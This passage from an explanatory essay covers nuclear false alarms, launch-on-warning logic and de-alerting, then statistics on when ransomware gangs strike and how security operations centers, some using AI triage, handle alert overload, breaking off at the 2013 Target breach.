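| Early-warning radars in the far north | about 15 minutes |
| Radars watching for missiles from submarines off the coast | 3 to 7 minutes |

A leader gets only part of that time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Its launch appears at the command post after 4 minutes, and officers take 4 more to judge the data and 5 to reach the president and explain the options. Sending the order to the crews and launching the missiles from their silos takes another 10 minutes. That leaves 7 minutes for the decision. If the missile comes from a submarine and lands in 12 minutes, the president has no time to decide before impact.

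### Bombers in the air

From the start of the 1960s, in Operation Chrome Dome, the Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air day and night, so that an attack could not catch them on the ground. Crews flew for about 24 hours at a time and refueled in the air. In 1966 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the flights to save about 123 million dollars a year, since the United States now had early-warning radars and a large missile force. The military objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day.

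On January 17, 1966, a US B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. Three of the B-52's four nuclear bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields, but there was no nuclear explosion. The US Navy took about 80 days to recover the fourth bomb from the Mediterranean. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to South Carolina, and Spain banned flights carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace.

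On January 21, 1968, another B-52 was circling near Thule air base in Greenland to keep watch on the early-warning radar there. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a cable had failed. Seat cushions stowed by a heating vent caught fire, and the crew bailed out. One of the seven died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice, where the explosives in all four bombs went off and spread plutonium. The United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert within days. Missiles in silos and submarines could already do the bombers' job, so the flights added risk but little protection. Bombers stayed on alert on the ground until 1991.

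### False alarms

The early-warning system also produced false alarms. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian air defense command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president. Officers then checked the radars and satellites directly, found no sign of missiles, and cancelled the alert. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack had passed from a test into the live display, in a way that investigators could never reproduce.

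NORAD's computers failed again the following spring. They regularly sent the other command posts messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the command plane taxied into position for takeoff. The sensors again showed no missiles. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and three days later the error recurred. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines again but the command plane did not move.

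During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation before calling him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, recounted this in his memoirs and attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dates it to November 1979. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980, and the White House memo partly supports him because it puts the June alarm in the early morning.

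The best-known Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when new satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

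On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how close this came to a crisis.

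### How sure a leader would have to be

A bomber that has taken off can be called back, but a missile can't. The break-even rule assumed that an unnecessary alert cost only money. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, B the loss that a leader would avert by launching before the enemy's missiles land, and C the harm done by launching at a country that has not attacked. Launching is then worthwhile only if

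q × B > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (B + C).

If C is 1,000 times B, the leader must be 99.9% sure that an attack is real before launching. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even, which is far too low to justify a launch but more than enough to justify starting a bomber's engines.

It is very hard to be 99.9% sure that a warning is real. The American system produced at least five false alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, from the National Security Archive, describes the earliest, in which a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile. Five in eight months is 7.5 a year. If the chance of a real attack was 1% a year, false alarms outnumbered real ones by 750 to 1. Even if an independent sensor wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in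 1,000, the chance of a real attack after both signals would be about 57%.

If an attack is 100 times as likely as usual in a crisis, the same two signals raise the chance that one is under way to over 99%. A false alarm that officers would doubt in a calm year could then look almost certain to be real.

### Did the safeguards work?

After the June alarms, Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the president that another malfunction might someday produce another false alert. He also said there was "no chance" that one would lead to irretrievable action, because people would check what the computers reported. The record supports him to some extent, since in every case somebody compared the warning with other evidence and went no further.

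In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan is much less confident. He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are bound to occur in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time for correction. Adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. The bomber over Thule was a safeguard, because its crew could explain why the radar there had gone silent. But if one of its bombs had exploded near the base, it would have destroyed the radar and killed the crew, which would have looked to the Strategic Air Command like the start of a war.

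Sagan also argues that timing helped the safeguards, and that officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise notes that relations with Moscow were calm enough in November 1979 for people to doubt the warning from the start. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, and a Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

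Officials blamed the chip or the tape, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also found poor management and computers unsuited to the job. In 1985, GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that fixing the chip and the testing problems had cost over $16 million.

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the five American alarms and the two in Moscow, gives a one-in-nine chance that the next such alarm would end in a launch. That is surely too high, because crews also handled many smaller alarms safely. But seven alarms without a launch are too few to support Brown's claim that there was no chance of disaster. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that Sagan lacked documents released since he wrote, and that accounts of the June alarms still differ in places.

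The milder response on June 6 may mean that officers had learned from June 3, or that they were beginning to discount warnings. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency" about handling false alerts. If officers discounted the warning of a real attack, they would lose minutes they needed to respond.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could give an order, so they built Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". According to the National Security Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers deep in a bunker would then fire special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles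 in their silos.

The better evidence indicates that Perimeter left the last step to people, although popular accounts describe a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. The bunker crew would still have had a choice, though perhaps a limited one. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied the system, worried that it put launch orders "in the hands of a few, with so much automation". Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published the system's rules or technical details.

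Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. That would explain why the Soviet Union built the system and kept it secret, since a secret system can reassure the country's own leaders even though it cannot deter an enemy.

A government could also announce such a system to frighten an opponent. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz with over 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 other citizens. In their scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When an automated system controlled the threat, the citizens were over 13% more likely to believe Russia would carry it out, and the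 members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense. Most people did not change their minds, but even a moderate effect gives governments a reason to claim they have automated a launch, whether or not they have.

### Weapons that can wait

A country whose weapons would survive a surprise attack does not need to react to a warning within minutes. The main weapons that would survive are missiles on submarines, because an enemy cannot easily find submarines at sea. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 970 warheads deployed on submarines, 400 on missiles in silos and 300 at bomber bases at home. If half the submarine warheads were at sea and a surprise attack destroyed everything else, about 485 warheads would survive. Even an attacker who chose the best possible moment would face retaliation that no country could bear.

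Submarines reduce B in the launch rule because the president could strike back even if the silo missiles were destroyed. The certainty needed to launch on a warning therefore moves even closer to 100%. The attacker gains less from surprise, and the defender can wait for explosions to confirm an attack.

Submarines have drawbacks. An American submarine near the Russian coast may be safe from attack, but its missiles shorten Russia's warning time. Keeping submarines at sea also wears out crews. Britain has four and always keeps at least one on patrol. Repair delays have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years, which Kristensen and Korda link to possible operating errors, accidents and personnel problems. Submarines could also become easier to find. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American arms control officials, raises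 the possibility that AI might one day make the oceans transparent.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means changing a weapon so that launching it takes hours or days instead of minutes. Technicians can remove the warheads, or lock open a switch in the silo so that the engine can't ignite. If launching took a day, nobody would have to decide in seven minutes whether to fire. Critics of high alert, such as Blair, argue that a false warning could start a nuclear war when weapons are kept ready to launch within minutes. He thinks the danger grew in the late 1970s, when the United States added to its war plans the option of launching while an attack was under way and weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first.

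The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that both sides might race to restore them in a crisis. Suppose two countries each have 400 missiles in silos, all off alert, and technicians can restore 200 a day. The country that starts six hours early has 50 missiles ready before the other has any. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, those 50 missiles can destroy only 25 of the other side's 400 if they carry one warhead each, but 200 if they carry eight. The race is therefore dangerous mainly when missiles carry many warheads and few other weapons would survive an attack. American silo missiles now carry one warhead each, but many Russian ones carry several. The United States has more warheads in storage, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026.

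Even if neither side could win a race to put missiles back on alert, the race might make a crisis worse, because each side would see the other's technicians at work and might think they were preparing to attack. Supporters of high alert also argue that an attacker has less reason to strike if the other side's missiles might be launched before the attack reaches their silos. A country cannot easily check that its rival's missiles are off alert, especially if the change is only in software. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the targets within minutes and nobody could verify the change.

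Countries have taken nuclear weapons off alert, but in favorable conditions. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by doing the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. No race to return forces to alert followed, but the Cold War was ending and the two countries had already agreed to cut their arsenals. Britain is a better example for a tenser time. Since 1998 it has said that its submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. It can accept this delay because the submarine would probably survive an attack. The argument for taking silo missiles off alert is therefore stronger for a country with safe submarines than for one that relies on missiles an enemy can find.

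### Postures and promises in 2026

China is moving towards higher alert. It stores most of its roughly 620 warheads apart from the missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may have placed up to 34 with its operational forces. The Pentagon says China is preparing for launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before enemy warheads land, and that its satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Like Russia and the United States, China appears to want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. In November 2025, it repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. India may have begun to carry about 12 warheads on a submarine that occasionally patrols, while Pakistan and North Korea are thought to keep their warheads in storage.

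The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and in November 2024 China agreed with the United States that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the 2024 agreement "a valuable first step". India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make this decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India has also sponsored a yearly UN resolution since 1998 that calls for taking nuclear weapons off alert.

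These commitments are political statements that are not verified by inspections, and they cover only the decision to launch. People kept control of that decision during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the danger came from false information from the computers. Kristensen and Korda believe that AI in nuclear command systems is now used mostly for supporting tasks, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

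In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian report from Pravda.Ru, says that no nuclear-armed state supported it and describes talks on a three-way agreement at the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued there repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and it contained no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

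## Cyberattacks at night, on weekends and on holidays

Missile and radar crews work around the clock, so an attacker gains little by choosing a Sunday. Most companies have fewer people watching their computers at night and on weekends, and anyone can look up a company's opening hours. Criminals seem to exploit this, especially those who use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. In the cases that security companies have investigated, the attackers show a marked preference for nights. The evidence that they also prefer weekends and holidays is weaker, although official warnings emphasize those times.

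### From entry to encryption

A ransomware gang usually spends hours or days inside a network before it encrypts anything. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, covers 661 cases that the company's teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. About two-thirds of the intrusions started with an attack on somebody's identity, such as a guessed or stolen password. The intruders then tried to get into the directory server, the computer that controls an organization's accounts and permissions, a median of 3.4 hours after breaking in.

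With an administrator's account, attackers can switch off antivirus software, delete backups and install programs on many machines. They usually copy files next, so that they can threaten to publish them. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. In Sophos's cases, attackers copied the files a little over three days after the attack began. Finally, they start the ransomware, often with scripts or scheduled tasks that run it on many machines.

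An intruder who wants to stay hidden may do better on a busy day, because an accounts clerk's login is one of hundreds at 11 a.m. but stands out at 3 a.m. *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), by the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists activity at unusual login times among the signs of an intrusion.

Ransomware can't stay hidden for long once it starts encrypting files, because the files stop opening and a ransom note appears. The loss then depends on how soon someone disconnects the machines it hasn't reached. Suppose it spreads to 100 machines an hour in a company that has 800. If it starts at 2 p.m. and staff disconnect the remaining machines after an hour, the company loses 100. If it starts at 1 a.m. and nobody notices until 9 a.m., the company loses all 800.

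An empty office matters less if the attackers start the ransomware everywhere at once, because some ransomware encrypts files too fast for staff to stop it at any hour. One strain encrypts 100,000 files in four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Ransomware Attacks Now Happen at Night*.

### Correcting for the length of the night

Sophos reports that gangs deployed 88.1% of ransomware during off-hours, the time outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, where the victim was. That sounds overwhelming, but working hours take up only 50 of the 168 hours in a week. The other 118 hours are about 70% of the week, so a gang that chose its hours at random would strike off-hours 70% of the time. To compare the two, divide each share of attacks by the number of hours:

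off-hours: 88.1% / 118 = 0.75% of attacks per hour

working hours: 11.9% / 50 = 0.24% of attacks per hour.

Attackers therefore make about 3.1 times as many deployments per hour outside working hours as during them. Sophos found that data theft happened off-hours in 78.85% of cases, which gives a ratio of only 1.6 by the same calculation. Theft is less noticeable than encryption, so the thief gains less from an empty office.

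Sophos also plotted the starting times of 321 attacks of all types since January 2023. It found that 37.1% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a sixth of the day. The four hours in which the fewest attacks began were all between 6 a.m. and noon.

An earlier study by the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, found a weaker pattern. In dozens of ransomware cases from 2017 to 2019, 49% of deployments happened on weekday nights and 27% on weekends, according to Security Affairs' *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours*. The total of 76% is only slightly more than an even spread across the week would produce. Deployments were about 1.3 times as frequent per hour outside working hours as during them.

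Sophos gives no separate figure for weekends, but it found deployments spread almost evenly over the seven days, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. If the spread were exactly even, weekends would account for two-sevenths of deployments, or 29%, and weekday nights for about 60%. In this table, the number in brackets is the hourly rate compared with working hours:

| Part of the week | Hours | FireEye, 2017–2019 | Sophos, 2026 report |
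|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 50 | 24% (1.0) | 12% (1.0) |
| Weekday nights | 70 | 49% (1.5) | about 60% (3.6) |
| Weekends | 48 | 27% (1.2) | about 29% (2.5) |

In both sets of cases, an hour on a weekday night was more dangerous than an hour on a weekend. The two ratios, 1.3 and 3.1, may differ because gangs have become more careful about timing, or only because the two companies have different clients. Mandiant found the same 76% in a later set of cases, mostly in the early morning, so the rise is uncertain.

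### The case for weekends

Weekends figure much more prominently in Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025). Semperis, which sells protection for directory servers, commissioned the underlying survey, which covered 1,500 IT and security professionals according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Among those whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year, 52% said it came on a weekend or holiday. The share ranged from 41% in Canada to 59% in Singapore.

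Weekends make up about 29% of days, and ten public holidays would raise the total to 31%. The survey's figures therefore imply that a weekend day or holiday is about 2.4 times as dangerous as a working day, while Sophos's even spread implies that the two are about equally dangerous.

The wording of the survey could account for much of the gap. A respondent whose organization suffered several attacks might answer yes if any of them fell on a weekend or holiday. If two attacks happen on random days, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69², or about 52%. Memory may add to the effect, because people remember an attack on Christmas better than one on an ordinary Tuesday. Some respondents may also have counted Friday evening as the weekend, or dated an attack by the Monday on which they found it.

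In its press release, Semperis (2025) also misreported the 52% as a share of all the organizations surveyed, rather than only those that had been attacked.

The survey is better evidence about staffing, because respondents can check that against a schedule. Of those with a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems, 78% cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. The most common reason, cited by 62%, was to give employees a life outside work, while 47% said the business was closed and 29% had not expected an attack. But a company that halves its team on Saturday probably has no more people than that on duty at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, so attackers don't need to wait for the weekend.

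### How far to trust the timing data

The companies that publish deployment times also sell protection. When Sophos (2026) announced its report, it recommended round-the-clock monitoring, which it sells. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and several competitors have found the same pattern. Malwarebytes, for example, told Infosecurity Magazine that most of its cases happened in the early morning in the victim's time zone. But a raw share such as 88% is more useful for selling protection than a ratio of 3.1.

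Case selection is a more serious problem. Companies often call in investigators after an attack has done harm, so if daytime staff stop most attempts within minutes, few of those attempts become cases. If gangs struck at random hours but were 3.1 times as likely to succeed off-hours, 88% of the attacks in the case files would still be off-hours. The ratio therefore reflects both when attackers choose to strike and how weak defenses are at that time, and the cases alone aren't enough to separate the two.

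According to Duo, FireEye analyst Vanderlee said that some attackers "possibly intentionally" chose nights and weekends because they expected a slower response. Others had set the ransomware to run after a user's action, so the victim's staff unknowingly determined the timing.

A gang might also strike at night because it works daytime hours in a distant time zone. Many ransomware criminals speak Russian, but Moscow working hours fit Sophos's data badly. A gang working there from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. in summer would hit New York between 3 a.m. and noon, which includes the quietest hours in the data. The busiest hours, 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. in the victim's local time, would be 6 to 10 a.m. in Moscow for a victim in New York and 1 to 5 a.m. for one in London. Gangs can also schedule the encryption in advance, so the hour of an attack is weak evidence of where they live.

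Researchers without a product to sell have mostly had to use other data, such as posts on leak sites, where ransomware gangs name victims and threaten to release stolen files. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) covers 27,629 posts by 325 gangs. The gangs posted about half as much on a weekend day as on a weekday. Posting was heaviest in December and fell below average in January. In a separate collection of 16,699 posts, 16% appeared on weekends (Positive Technologies, *Ransomware operators' workday*).

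These are the dates when gangs published their claims, not when they attacked. Sadayappan and colleagues add that gangs typically list only victims who refuse to negotiate or pay, and sometimes invent victims. The posts still suggest that the criminals take weekends off. If they also prefer to deploy ransomware on weekdays, that would offset the attraction of an empty office on Saturday and help explain why Sophos found an even spread.

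### Bangladesh, Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya

The clearest example of an attack timed around a weekend was a bank theft, not a ransomware attack. In May 2015 someone opened dollar accounts at a bank in the Philippines and left them untouched until February 4, 2016, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Anatomy of a bank robbery* (2016). Intruders also got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and, Fortune (2016) reported, probably watched for weeks to learn how it withdrew money from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Around midnight on February 4, a Thursday, they sent New York 35 payment orders in the central bank's name, totaling nearly a billion dollars.

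Byron, in *Hackers chose weekend to break into BB systems*, points out that weekends fall on different days in the countries involved. In Bangladesh the weekend is Friday and Saturday. Philippine banks also closed on the Monday for Chinese New Year. The three banking systems were open on these days:

| | Fri, Feb 5 | Sat, Feb 6 | Sun, Feb 7 | Mon, Feb 8 | Tue, Feb 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | closed | closed | open | open | open |
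| New York | open | closed | closed | open | open |
| Philippines | open | closed | closed | closed | open |

Midnight in Dhaka is 1 p.m. in New York, so the New York Fed was open to receive the orders while the bank that had supposedly sent them was closed. According to American Banker, the Fed approved five orders and later that night sent Bangladesh questions about 12 others. FA Magazine reports that Bangladeshi officials who had noticed something wrong telephoned New York on Saturday and Sunday but reached nobody. Tuesday was the first day that banks in all three countries were open, more than four days after the theft began.

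The Fed paid out 101 million dollars, of which 81 million went to the Philippines. Luck helped to stop the other payment orders. Das and Spicer, two Reuters reporters, found that the address of the Philippine bank contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The match prompted a closer look at the orders.

The American attacks of 2021 fit the pattern less well. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, was hit by ransomware just before the Mother's Day weekend. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7, and that the company had shut down the whole pipeline by 6:10. The control room ran day and night, so it could respond quickly even at that hour. But the pipeline stayed closed for about a week because the company could not safely restart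 it until it knew how far the intruders had got.

Kaseya makes software that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. The gang REvil attacked it on Friday, July 2, at the start of the Fourth of July weekend. The ransomware spread through Kaseya's customers to up to 1,500 other businesses, according to Vumetric's *FBI, CISA* (2021). Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. on the US east coast. Sophos's definition would count that as off-hours for a European victim but as working hours for an American one, even though the American staff were about to leave for three days. Classifying attacks by the hour and day of the week therefore misses some that were timed for a holiday.

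On August 31, shortly before the Labor Day weekend, the FBI and CISA issued their advisory. It cites these two attacks and one on the meat producer JBS over the Memorial Day weekend, without naming the victims. The agencies reasoned that a holiday gives attackers a head start because IT teams are short-handed for longer than usual. They recommended continuous monitoring and on-call security staff, but said they had no specific information about an attack planned for Labor Day.

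Three attacks are weak evidence that gangs prefer holidays. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints in the first seven months of 2021, and about 600 of the attacks would have fallen on weekends if they had come on random days. BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* cites an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that began on a Sunday and one on the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace that came on a Friday evening. But 37% of all hours fall between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, so such examples would be easy to find in any year even if gangs chose their times at random.

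The advice was still sensible. Having someone on call costs much less than a full shift, so even an ordinary level of risk could justify it, and an attack can run unnoticed for longer over a holiday.

### What round-the-clock monitoring is associated with

About 69% of Sophos's cases involved companies that pay it to watch their networks day and night. The other 31% came from its incident-response teams, which companies typically call when they think they have been attacked. The median dwell time, from entry to detection, was two days for the monitored clients and five for the incident-response clients.

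This comparison does not control for other differences between the companies. Those that pay for monitoring may also have better passwords, newer software and more money. The two groups also count different intrusions. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 100 intrusions, of which 60 end after a day because the intruder gives up and 40 last five days. If the monitored group notices all 100, its median dwell time is one day. If the other group notices only the 40 long ones, its median is five days, even though monitoring shortened none of the intrusions.

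The mix of cases affects such medians. Sophos's overall figure fell from four days to two in its previous report because the company began including monitored clients, according to SecurityBrief UK. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days, partly because Mandiant handles more espionage cases, in which intruders try to stay hidden for months.

Monitoring probably does shorten some intrusions, since nobody can stop a night attack that goes unseen until morning. But two days is still enough time for some gangs to deploy ransomware. In almost a third of Mandiant's earlier cases, they did so within 48 hours of getting in. In Sophos's cases, detection also came 1.87 hours after the data theft, when a quick response could still prevent encryption but not the theft. Preventing encryption at night requires someone on duty who can pick out the real alarm among many and disconnect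 a machine, or software that does so automatically.

Many companies have no one watching off-hours because of the cost. Covering one seat for those 118 hours a week takes about three full-time employees, or some 300,000 dollars a year at 100,000 dollars each. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, puts the average recovery bill at 1.7 million dollars. If coverage could prevent that entire bill in the 88% of attacks that come off-hours, it would save an average of about 1.5 million dollars per attack, so it would be worth paying for only if the company expected at least one attack every five years. If 20 companies shared the coverage, the break-even chance of an attack would fall from 20% to 1% a year, which is the economic case for services like the one Sophos sells. In the survey, 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before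 encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

Monitoring may also change the date of the attack. Better monitoring makes it riskier to wait for a holiday but hardly affects the choice between attacking this afternoon and attacking tonight. Suppose an intruder is ready to start the ransomware at noon on a Tuesday, and the defender has a 50% chance of finding an intruder in any two days. An intruder who waits until 11 p.m. has about an 85% chance of still being inside. One who waits until midnight at the end of Friday has about a 30% chance, so a weekend attack would have to be nearly three times as profitable as one on Tuesday night to be worth the wait. If the defender needs five days for a 50% chance, the figures are 94% and 62%, and the weekend attack need be only about 1.5 times as profitable. The next night is always less than a day away, which may be why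 gangs favor nights but strike on any day of the week.

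## Alert overload in security operations centers and AI triage

A company that pays people to watch its network all night can still miss a ransomware gang, because the alert that would reveal the gang arrives among thousands of others. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of security operations centers (SOCs) run around the clock, but that a fully staffed one most commonly has two to ten people. Security companies now sell AI systems that read the alerts first, close most of them and pass the rest to a person. Trials show that this saves a lot of work, but they measure time saved much better than attacks missed.

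### From sensor to analyst

Monitoring programs on a company's computers and network record events such as logins, downloads and connections. Rules raise an alert when these records match patterns typical of attacks. A central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects the alerts and the records behind them and puts the alerts in a queue.

First-tier analysts triage this queue, sorting alerts into those to investigate, defer or close. They escalate serious or doubtful alerts to more experienced colleagues on the second and third tiers. A closed alert may never be reviewed again. Many first-tier analysts follow a playbook, a written procedure for each type of alert. Kersten (2023) notes that in some SOCs that serve outside customers, the playbook reduces the analyst to carrying out an algorithm.

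Sorting alerts well takes local knowledge that no playbook contains. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on accounts from 21 practitioners at seven SOCs. One team spent time on a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a security tool somebody had installed without telling them. Another SOC monitors a shop that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alert. The SOC can't switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the command.

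The figure in the title of "99% False Positives" is one analyst's remark about his own SOC, not a measurement. Analysts in the study used "false positive" to mean two things. A false alarm, as the analysts used the term, is an alert with no security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule, although the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old program needs it. Analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

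False alarms and accurate alerts about accepted risks both take up an analyst's time, but they need different remedies. A more accurate sensor removes false alarms, but it still flags an old version of Java that the company has decided to accept. To dismiss that alert, a person or an automated system has to know about the decision.

### How many alerts, and how many anyone reads

According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey found that the average organization received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. Crogl, which sells AI for this work, commissioned the survey. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also sponsored by a vendor, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts, and reports that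 nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

These shares depend on what respondents count as investigating. In the Ponemon survey, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day, or 229 each, which leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor's survey, reports an average investigation time of about 75 minutes. Many of the alerts in the 37% were probably checked only briefly.

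Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois analyzed 115.6 million network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. The alerts came from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing center with a nine-member SOC. At least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% were benign triggers. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks.

Only 11 attacks succeeded in that period, so 0.01% is roughly 1,000 alerts per attack. One night in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and used it to attack other machines, which set off 1,069 alerts of a single type. An attack that triggers so many alerts gives analysts many chances to notice it, but four of the 11 could not have been detected from network alerts at all. Yang (2024), presenting the study, showed that the times when staff discovered attacks followed their working hours more closely than the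 times when attacks began did. The figures come from one research institution with an unusually open network, and a bank's could be quite different.

Staff shortages make the queue worse. Crowley found that SOC staff most commonly stay three to five years and that 62% think their employer does too little to keep good people. If people stay four years on average, a team of eight loses two a year, along with what they knew about old Java versions and drop tables. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that lack of skilled staff was also the most common main challenge in the 2026 edition of the survey, though only 14% of practitioners chose it. In the same edition, 36% of security executives said management either failed to understand the urgency of keeping staff or did not engage with the problem (SANS, 2026).

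### Target's alerts in 2013

The American retailer Target lost 40 million customers' card details in late 2013, although its systems had raised the alarm before the data left. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses. The attackers got into Target's network on November 12, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month they had installed software that copied card details on most of Target's tills.

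On November 30 the attackers put a second program on a Target server to carry the stolen data out. A FireEye detection system that Target had bought for $1.6 million a few months earlier raised an urgent alert, then another when the attackers updated the program around midnight on December 2. Data began to leave that day. Target found out only on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted it.

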